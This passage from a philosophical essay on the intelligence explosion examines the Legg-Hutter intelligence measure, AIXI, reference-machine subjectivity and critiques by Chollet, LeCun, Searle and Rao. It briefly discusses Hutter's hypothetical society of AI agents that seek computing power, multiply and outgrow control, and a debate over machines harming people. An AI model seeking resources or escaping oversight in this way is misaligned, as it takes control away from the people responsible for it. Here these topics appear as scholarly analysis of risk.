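Hutter's own way forward is to say what intelligence is without mentioning observers. An explosion that nobody saw would then be no stranger than an avalanche that nobody saw. He uses a measure that he and the AI researcher Shane Legg had proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and drew out a common core: the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

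Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, whether a program follows the rule or a person pushing buttons does.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. The rewards define the goal.
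- **E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
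- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had brought rewards before.

Speed makes no difference to the score because the agent and the environment take turns. An agent that needs a century to choose a move scores the same as one that makes the same move in a second. Unlike Muehlhauser and Salamon, Legg and Hutter refuse to divide by the resources a system uses. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The formula therefore separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Faster computers raise an agent's score only if the agent uses the extra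 steps to choose better actions.

### AIXI and the ceiling

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives each the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The score averages rewards over the same environments with the same weights, so AIXI gets the highest score by construction.

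AIXI does not perform best in every environment. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that you would not want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. It would have to work out what sort of universe it was in, while a system designed for driving starts with much of the knowledge it needs about roads.

No agent can score above 1, because the total reward in any environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The highest possible score is AIXI's. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can compute K for every environment, but real agents could get closer and closer to its score.

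Hutter says that, at face value, an upper limit on intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He illustrates this with a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe. Perfect strategies exist and are easy to learn, and once the inhabitants know one, faster computers only let them play the same moves sooner.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computing. So chess programs can keep improving for a very long time without reaching perfect play. Suppose the perfect program has intelligence *I* = 1, and the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*. Intelligence then rises steadily and reaches 1 at time 1, with no explosion.

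Suppose we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*) instead. A program that scored 0.9 on the old scale scores 10 on the new one, 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000. As *t* approaches 1, the new score grows towards infinity, so it has a mathematical singularity even though the programs play the same moves as before.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. A gain of 0.001 seems to him to make a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, and he would call a perfect player a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. He admits that it is hard to make such arguments rigorous. He also sees a case on the other side, because a tiny lead can have enormous consequences. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize, and among agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide which of them survive. (Ord treats the choice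 of scale more generally.)

A ceiling, like the physical limits Chalmers expects, leaves room for an intelligence explosion if people are far below it. Hutter thinks they probably are, although he can't rule out that they are close to it. Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might not score very highly even compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

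That suggestion also implies that the score may have little to do with what people care about. What happens on Earth is a tiny part of all computable environments, so a machine could far outscore us without being much help here. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that critics may object for this reason to averaging over all computable environments. One remedy they mention is to choose a different reference machine, which changes how much each environment counts.

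### The choice of reference machine

The effect of such a change is easiest to see with two agents and three environments. The third and fourth columns give alternative weights for the environments.

| Environment | Rewards of P and Q | First weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P 0.9, Q 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| B | P 0.2, Q 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | P 0.2, Q 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Score** | | **P 0.525, Q 0.5125** | **P 0.2625, Q 0.70** |

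With the first weights, P's score is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525, slightly higher than Q's. With the weights reversed, Q scores much higher than P, though neither agent has changed. If P had designed Q, intelligence would have fallen slightly from one generation to the next under the first weights, but more than doubled under the reversed weights.

The weights depend on the reference machine, just as a computer program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for chess, a program that plays chess can be one word long. In the toy case, the shortest programs for A, B and C could be 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

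Legg and Hutter thought a standard theorem gave them some protection. With a suitable translator, any universal machine can run the programs of any other, so switching machines never lengthens a shortest program by more than the length of the translator. In the toy case, no length changes by more than 2 bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so 2 bits change a weight fourfold, enough to reverse the ranking. A 20-bit translator could change weights by a factor of about a million.

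They conceded in 2007 that rankings might change with the reference machine, but expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that, without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be about as large as the scale allows. For one proof, they take an AIXI designed for one reference machine and define an environment that never rewards any agent that begins with the same action as this AIXI, and gives the maximum reward to all others. They can then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. Measured with the second machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99.

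In another proof, they keep the scoring unchanged and design AIXI for a bad reference machine. They pick any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that seems normal until the agent departs from that behaviour, at which point the rewards stop forever. An AIXI that begins by giving this environment enough weight will stick to the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects some reward for doing so, so it never discovers that departing wouldn't really stop the rewards. If the prescribed behaviour is bad enough, this AIXI gets close to the lowest possible score. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can also get as close as you like to the highest score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

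A defender could reply that nobody would seriously use such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural and hope that their results will help others find a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller had looked for one by asking which machines other machines can most easily simulate, but he found that the question had no stable answer. We could instead allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Short translators might not keep out the bad machines anyway, because one that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

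The problem is still open. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which is about the theory of prediction that AIXI uses, offers a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially suitable for prediction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) treats a theory with the same mathematical basis differently, counting as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine. This is reasonable for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence. The same requirement would stop the intelligence measure from ranking any agent above another. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. So if two agents earn different rewards in any environment, each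 beats the other somewhere, and we can rank either one higher by choosing a machine that gives the right environment enough weight.

Legg and Hutter called their measure objective and "in no way anthropocentric". Legg and Veness (2011) repeat the second claim in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which tries to turn the measure into a practical test. The measure is only partly objective. Once someone has fixed the reference machine, an agent's score is a definite number that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. But we know of nothing that settles which machine to use, and the choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. The preference for simple environments is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects the use of Occam's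 razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify the weights.

The claim about anthropocentrism holds up better. The formula doesn't refer to human language, bodies or brains, and the choice of a reference machine, even if arbitrary, need not be human-centred. People bring in human interests when they apply the formula. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say their use of the score is "not literal", and they describe superintelligence by comparison with people. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

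Such a standard is centred on humans, but it does not project human traits onto machines. Limiting the list of tasks makes some comparisons more secure. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over finitely many tasks, which has the same form as the toy case. An agent that earned 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 in the three toy environments would outscore both P and Q under any positive weights. A lineage whose members improved in this way would be getting better at the listed tasks under any such weights, though people could still disagree about which tasks to list.

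### Do the uploaded humans matter?

Hutter uses uploaded humans to help readers imagine the scenario, and says that much of his analysis should hold however the machines come about. His analysis of the uniform speed-up does, since a simulated thermostat in a simulated room would behave the same way at any speed. Words such as "notice" and "experience" suggest a mind, but we can make the same point without them by saying that no record inside the simulation would show the change.

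The claim that extra inhabitants leave individual intelligence bounded relies more on the human picture, because it assumes that we can say how much computing each individual has. This is easy for uploaded humans, who are separate individuals. It is harder for a thousand programs that share all their results at every step, since we could count them as a thousand small agents or one large one. If they are one agent, adding programs gives it more computing, and the bound no longer holds. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies and requiring it to outperform large groups of people.

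The formula needs only an agent that acts and an environment that gives rewards, so Deep Blue has a score whether or not it wants anything. Hutter's society, however, needs agents that compete for computing power. He bases this competition on selection rather than human ambition, arguing that agents that seek computing power will tend to get more of it and multiply until they make up most of the society. Natural selection works the same way on bacteria, which he mentions as an example of things that spread successfully without being very intelligent.

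He expects this competition to produce agents more and more like AIXI, until the society approaches a society of AIXIs. But AIXI is guaranteed to be optimal only in computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains other AIXIs. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a 2025 extension of the theory in which agents can reason about others like themselves.

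The competition also depends on how the society is organised. If one company owned every program, it could decide which ones to copy and could delete any that used more computing power than it had allotted them. Hutter recognises that a simulated world might have a single inhabitant, or might be so tightly controlled that it is better regarded as one organism. He says intelligence would need a quite different definition in such worlds, and he leaves them out of the rest of his analysis.

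## The case that intelligence is not one quantity that can explode

Hutter's formula combines an agent's many scores into a single number, and someone has to choose how much each score counts. Some critics think this choice is arbitrary because there is no single quantity for the number to measure. In their view, machines can get better at many things, but "machine intelligence" is not a quantity that can rise, so it cannot explode either.

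The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most direct version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments.
2. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and hopeless with others.
3. To say which of two such systems is more intelligent overall, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
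4. No way of doing this is the correct one. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y will give a very different result and be about as plausible.
5. A graph of an intelligence explosion has time along the bottom and intelligence up the side. If systems have no definite order on the vertical axis, intelligence can't be what is growing.

An IQ test would not provide the missing ordering, because a score that correlates with broader abilities in people may not do so in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on such tests, and nobody thinks this alone shows that they match people's overall abilities.

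### Ahead on any weighting

The weak point is between steps 4 and 5. Two plausible models can rank many pairs of systems differently and still rank others the same way. When every reasonable model ranks a pair the same way, the arbitrary choice of model doesn't matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say, for example, that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

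One system *dominates* another on a list of abilities if it is at least as good at all of them and better at some. Good's ultraintelligent machine dominates every human, because he defined it as far surpassing anyone at every intellectual activity. To say "far", he needs some measure for each activity, such as how many errors a programmer makes or how long a proof takes to find. But he doesn't need a common unit for comparing skill at proofs with skill at programming.

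A made-up case with two abilities shows what dominance can settle. Each number is a score on a separate test.

| | Repairing programs | Designing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Best human at each job | 6 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 |
| Machine B | 10 | 3 |
| Machine C | 12 | 6 |

Machine A beats the best human at both jobs, so it has the higher average however much each job counts. Whether Machine B beats the humans depends on the weighting. If the two jobs count equally, B averages 6.5 and the humans 5.5. If chip design counts three times as much as repair, B averages 4.75 and the humans 5.25. The table gives no basis for choosing a weighting, so the question of whether B is more intelligent than people has no answer.

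Two machines, A and C, could each surpass people in every mental ability while each surpasses the other in some. If A designed C, there would be no fact about whether intelligence had risen from A to C, even though both would be more intelligent than people.

Whether one agent dominates another also depends on which tasks are on the list. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, but Good's much shorter list contains only the intellectual activities of people. Even on that list, a machine might never outperform people at every activity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from that of machines. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle.

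Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for exceptions, since it requires a system to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest", not in every one. Someone could still rank such a machine below people by giving nearly all the weight to the exceptions, but they would then have to explain why an ability like recognising strawberries matters more than science and engineering combined. Good's argument can tolerate many such exceptions, because designing machines is the only activity it relies on to keep the process going.

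However, observing dominance doesn't establish what produces it. In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", Robin Hanson imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness. They use it to become a better person, which helps them make a better theory, and after a few rounds they are so much better at everything that they can take over the world. The story sounds silly because "better" sums up what we like about many different things, and we have no reason to expect one theory of how to improve them all. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" sums up many different mental abilities in the same way.

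Good's machine could exist even if Hanson is right, since engineers might improve a thousand abilities one by one, but this would be slow. A rapid rise in many abilities is more plausible if improving one improves many others. The obvious candidate is the ability to learn, because a system that learns more from its experience can become better at whatever it has experience of.

### Can any learner be general?

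François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, denied that any ability could be general in this way. His 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row, exactly as many sequences continue with tails as with heads. Predicting heads will therefore do no better than guessing, and neither will any other rule of prediction.

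Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but replies that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again. He compares several ways of predicting the next flip in a world with patterns:

- **A fixed rule** always gives heads a probability of 73%. This is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time.
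- **Laplace's rule of succession** learns from the flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 1/2 at the start and 5/6 after four heads in a row. It needs a couple of hundred flips to do about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, but it can also learn the 7% coin.
- **A person** can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads.
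- **Solomonoff induction**, the uncomputable method of prediction behind AIXI, can learn any pattern that a short enough program could produce.

Each predictor handles a wider range of patterns than the one before, so "more general" has a meaning even though none of them is general in the theorem's sense. This answers the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't provide a scale. The fixed rule still predicts slightly better on the coin it was designed for, and a person would probably judge the bias of an irregular coin less accurately than Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal and claims it only for large differences.

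Chollet also argued that an animal's intelligence is specialised for being that animal. For example, a newborn human brain put into an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, because it expects hands that grab and eyes that move with the head. Yudkowsky answers that humans solve a broader problem, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. He also expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

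These replies are fair, but both use examples that depend on equipment. Nobody reached the Moon with their brain alone, and a person needs an aeroplane to fly. So the examples partly support another of Chollet's claims, that much of what we call human intelligence is outside the brain.

### Brains, culture and tools

In his own summary of his essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can do. As evidence, he says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and cannot learn language when they return to human culture. If he is right, a better artificial brain would achieve little by itself.

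Yudkowsky replies that children could evolve to depend on other people because almost every child grew up among them. The failure of isolated children therefore doesn't show that no mind could manage without a culture to learn from. He points to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, playing against itself for three days and reaching a level far above any human's. He adds that humans must also have developed civilisation on their own, since no aliens taught them.

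AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture in at least one field, though Go is an unusually favourable one. A program can play as many games as its computers allow, and the result is known as soon as each game ends. A medical researcher must wait to see whether patients recover. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers, but large experiments take time and cost a lot of money. Machines can also learn from human culture, since developers train language models on much of what people have written down.

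In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including by means of technology. They say that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved enormously, and that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. They infer that if machines overtake human techne, the change will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could control it.

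To show how much cognitive ability can achieve, Yudkowsky says that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today, so the example shows the power of accumulated knowledge rather than better brains. His comparison between humans and chimpanzees is more relevant to what a better brain could do, though humans also have far more culture.

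The argument that the transition would be slow is weaker. If people vary widely in techne, a machine that has overtaken the least capable person still has a long way to go before it overtakes the most capable, but we don't know how fast it would get there. The history of techne could even support the expectation of an explosion, because this kind of problem-solving ability grew enormously while brains stayed almost the same. The ability to do AI research is also mostly techne, since it depends on computers, software and the published results of others. So Jebari and Lundborg's distinction gives us a reason to doubt that a cleverer brain would be enough for an explosion, but it doesn't rule out an explosion of techne.

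### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, which people do badly because they have too little memory.

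Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun then narrowed his complaint to a matter of wording. *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, in Crypto India Magazine, quotes him as objecting to "the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'".

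Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant. With the limits people actually have, they argue, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

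Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, since Hassabis is talking about what brains can do in principle and LeCun about what they can do in practice. Neither claim has much bearing on an intelligence explosion. A person with enough paper and a few million years could carry out the steps of a chess program, but so could a very simple computer with enough memory, so we can't use generality in Hassabis's sense to rank one system above another. In LeCun's example, machines plainly outperform people, and we can make that comparison without the idea of general intelligence.

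Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. With a fixed budget of energy and computing, a system that learns only to fold proteins should beat one that must also learn to fold laundry. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, set a new standard of accuracy because its designers built it for that one task. This is a good reason to doubt that one machine will be the best at everything, but not to doubt the improvement loop, because a specialist in designing AI systems could keep the loop going while other specialists handled other tasks.

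The goal the four propose in place of general intelligence is close to Good's. They call it superhuman adaptable intelligence and define it as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to take on useful tasks that humans can't do. Since humans can design AI systems, such a machine could learn to do it better than we can, and Good's argument could start from there. Good's machine already surpasses us at everything, while theirs has to learn each task and need not master them all at once. But they don't object to comparing machines with people task by task, which is all that dominance requires. They even suggest measuring how fast a system acquires new skills. One system may learn languages faster than another but motor skills more slowly, so this measure too will sometimes fail to rank two systems.

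### One capacity or many

People who agree about what a machine can do may still disagree about what this shows about its intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disagreements to assumptions that researchers seldom state. *Realists* hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can compare systems by how closely they approach it. Hutter's AIXI is a clear example of this view. *Pluralists* hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular sort of agent and environment, and that no common measure applies to them all.

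Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well on featureless ground, but an animal in a forest does better by following landmarks. A realist sees two solutions to the same problem of planning a route. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human observer's description, and that the two animals face different problems.

The two views lead to different readings of the same results in AI:

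| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do steadily better on many tests | They are approaching general intelligence | Developers have become good at optimising for those tests |
| A new ability appears suddenly at a certain size | The model has made a real leap in reasoning | The scoring makes gradual progress look sudden |
| A capable model fails at something people find easy | More training or a better design will fix it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from a person |

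In 2023, Microsoft researchers saw GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating success at particular tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeated a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

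More data could probably settle some of this dispute, though Oldenburg and colleagues treat much of it as a clash of paradigms that data cannot settle. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. Someone who sees only the test scores rise may think the model has suddenly learned arithmetic, but they can check by counting correct digits. Researchers can also test whether a model that improves on familiar tests improves on unfamiliar ones, which is direct evidence of whether its abilities have anything in common.

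Not everyone fits on one side. LeCun sounds like a pluralist when he denies that general intelligence exists, but he also says that intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. This is a single account of intelligence that applies to cats, people and machines.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of strict pluralism. If every strategy that lets a species survive counts as intelligence, slime moulds are intelligent in their own way and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask instead how efficient or innovative a system is, or how dangerous it is to others. A pluralist who refuses to say that machines are becoming more intelligent could therefore still expect them to become far more innovative than people very quickly.

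### What could still explode

The objection succeeds against the idea of a single number for all minds. A claim that some machine will be a hundred times as intelligent as a person means nothing until someone chooses which abilities to count, how to score each one and how to combine the scores, and other choices may be just as reasonable. Thorstad questions a thirty-three-million-fold increase in intelligence, a figure that assumes intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He says that even someone who accepts the figure must explain why that much intelligence would bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

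Thorstad makes the same point against Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. If so, even among people, greater intelligence doesn't always bring a greater ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers could compare only their design ability, as his argument about the capacity G allows. But Thorstad replies that the example would then prove very little, because it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

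This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the claim could be stated without a general scale. It could be about the ability to do AI research, where Ord places the feedback loop. Finding out whether machines are getting better at that doesn't require deciding how much chess counts compared with poetry.

AI research involves several abilities, such as writing code, choosing experiments and working out why a training run failed, so two systems may be hard to rank overall. But a fixed test can often rank them on one part of AI research, for example by scoring the best program that each system writes in ninety days.

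An explosion in this narrower ability would not necessarily be the one Good described. Successive generations of machines could far surpass people in AI research and remain mediocre at diplomacy or surgery. In Chalmers's terms, G would have exploded without a corresponding increase in H.

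## The case that a computer is not a single mind

Pluralists deny that "intelligence" names one quantity that could grow. Other critics ask what the quantity would belong to. When people say that an AI "improves itself", they seem to picture something like a person with one point of view, who notices her own faults and fixes them. A computer may contain nothing like that. A program can run across ten thousand processors or share one processor with thousands of other programs, and an engineer can pause it, copy it and restart it later in another country.

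John Searle, Venkatesh Rao, Francis Heylighen and Michael Timothy Bennett have each based an argument on doubt that a computer is a single mind. They start from different premises and deny different kinds of unity, so a reply that answers one argument may not answer the others.

### Searle's chess room

In a 1999 review for *The New York Review of Books*, the philosopher John Searle discussed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected growing computer power to produce machines that were conscious and far more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, Searle granted everything Kurzweil predicted about what computers would be able to do. He objected to the way Kurzweil described it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

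1. Some features of the world, such as the mass of a mountain, don't depend on what anyone thinks. Searle calls them observer-independent. Other features exist only because people treat things in a certain way, as when they treat a piece of paper as a dollar bill. He calls these observer-relative.
2. Voltages in a computer change whatever anyone thinks. But these changes count as arithmetic, or as moves in a chess game, only because people interpret them that way.
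3. In the observer-independent sense, to be intelligent is to have mental processes and solve problems with them. Searle is more intelligent than his dog in this sense.
4. A computer has no mental processes, so in this sense it has no intelligence at all. People can still call it more intelligent than themselves, but only as a metaphor for the fact that it gets better results, as a pocket calculator does.

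To support the last step, Searle adapts his 1980 Chinese room argument to chess. A man who can't play chess sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols, and he looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols. He doesn't know that the symbols stand for positions and moves, but with a good enough rule book he wins. The man understands nothing about chess, so Searle infers that running the same program isn't enough to make a computer understand it either. He thinks Garry Kasparov's real opponents in 1997 were the engineers who built Deep Blue.

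Searle denies that a computer is one agent. He finds no player inside Deep Blue with aims of its own, because the only aims involved are those of its engineers. His second step also gives some reason to doubt that a computer is a single thing, except physically, because whether its circuits are running one program or several may be a matter of interpretation. But he gives no reason to doubt that machines could form one lineage.

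A change to Searle's example shows that his argument has little bearing on an intelligence explosion. Suppose the symbols now describe a rule book, and the man follows instructions for turning them into a description of a better one. People outside print the result and pass it in to replace the old book. After fifty rounds, the man still doesn't understand the symbols, but the latest rule book might be far better than the original at producing rule books. Whether it would be better depends on the rules, and Searle's argument doesn't address that.

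A defender of Searle could reply that "better" is observer-relative too, so the growth would exist only relative to an observer. But money is one of Searle's own examples of something observer-relative, and in November 1923 a loaf of bread in Berlin cost about 200 billion marks. The paper was money only because Germans treated it as money, but pointing this out would not have stopped the inflation. Similarly, people choose which test to give a machine, but the score depends on how the machine performs.

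Searle also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a computer that simulates a stomach can't digest a pizza. This is true, but design, unlike digestion, produces a description rather than a chemical. If a program simulated an engineer well enough to draw a chip, a factory could use the drawing just as it would use a human engineer's.

Searle went further in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that computers could not set out on their own to destroy us, because they have no beliefs, desires or motives. He conceded that behaviour is enough if we only want a machine to fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought we should worry about a malicious machine only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because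 the danger lies in what machines do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom had explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. It gave an example of software doing harm without malice: the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because its software was faulty.

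These replies concern danger, but they apply equally to an explosion, which also consists of things that machines do. Searle's argument does have force against people who expect a machine to start improving itself because it is ambitious. They have to say what in the machine would have the same effect as ambition. It could be as simple as a programmer's instruction to keep rewriting a program until its test score stops rising. A machine following that instruction has a goal only in the sense that Good's homing missile has one.

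### Rao and the missing point of view

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), argues that special fears of AI are "not even wrong", like a fear of ghosts. By hyperanthropomorphism he means ascribing to machines "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves, such as intelligence, intention and self-awareness. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who said that there is something it is like to be a bat, meaning that a bat has experiences from its own point of view. Rao's main steps are:

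1. Words like "intelligence" and "intention" get their meaning from beings that there is something it is like to be.
2. Such a being has a coherent experience of a world. It separates itself from everything else, and it sorts its perceptions accordingly.
3. The most promising way to give a machine such experience is to put it in a particular place, in a body that it tries to protect.
4. A language model trained on text and pictures from the internet has no place and no body, and its data is a "junk-heap" that isn't about the world in the way that a baby's visual field is.
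5. So there is nothing it is like to be a language model, and a "superintelligent" one makes as much sense as Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

Rao accepts that nonliving things might have experiences. He imagines someone replacing a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job, and finds no good reason why the salamander's experience would have to disappear. He even allows that there may have been something it was like to be AlphaGo Zero.

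So Rao thinks that a language model, unlike an animal, isn't a single thing with a boundary between itself and the world. He also thinks that it can't be much of an agent without such a boundary. Like Searle, he doesn't discuss whether a series of machines could form one lineage.

The first step is the weakest. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention and that a cheap chip does arithmetic better than people, without claiming that there is anything it is like to be either. He then demands that someone show how "general" intelligence extends these simple cases. That is reasonable, but it returns us to the question of whether many abilities make up one quantity, which we can discuss without asking whether the machine has a point of view.

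Rao's joke about bus timetables has the same problem. He says a printed timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead, so by that standard it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. In *beyond hyperanthropomorphism*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader answered that if roadworks divert the buses, the timetable will be wrong. A chess program, by contrast, can respond to whatever its opponent plays. We can see this difference by watching what each of them does.

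The fourth step is partly a prediction about which methods will work. Most of the text on the internet is people's writing about the world, so it contains a good deal of information about the world. Developers now also train language models by running the programs the models write and checking the results. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that if a body turns out to be necessary, people can train an AI in a robot body.

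Rao thought a special danger arising by this route was about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real. He told readers of the essay that a hundred times more computing power would not make an agent a hundred times more effective in the world, and that people may already be close to the level where more computing stops helping. If he is right about that, an intelligence explosion will fizzle out. The claim that one will happen would then be false, but it would still be coherent, because a nonsensical claim cannot be false.

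Rao is more convincing about how people slip into projection. They start with something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, call it intelligence, and assume that intention and sentience will increase with it. They give the combination a name, such as "superintelligence", and predict what it will do as if it were a character in a story. Someone who claims only that machines will get better at designing machines is not projecting in this way, but may start to when asked what the machines will want.

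### Heylighen's brain in a vat

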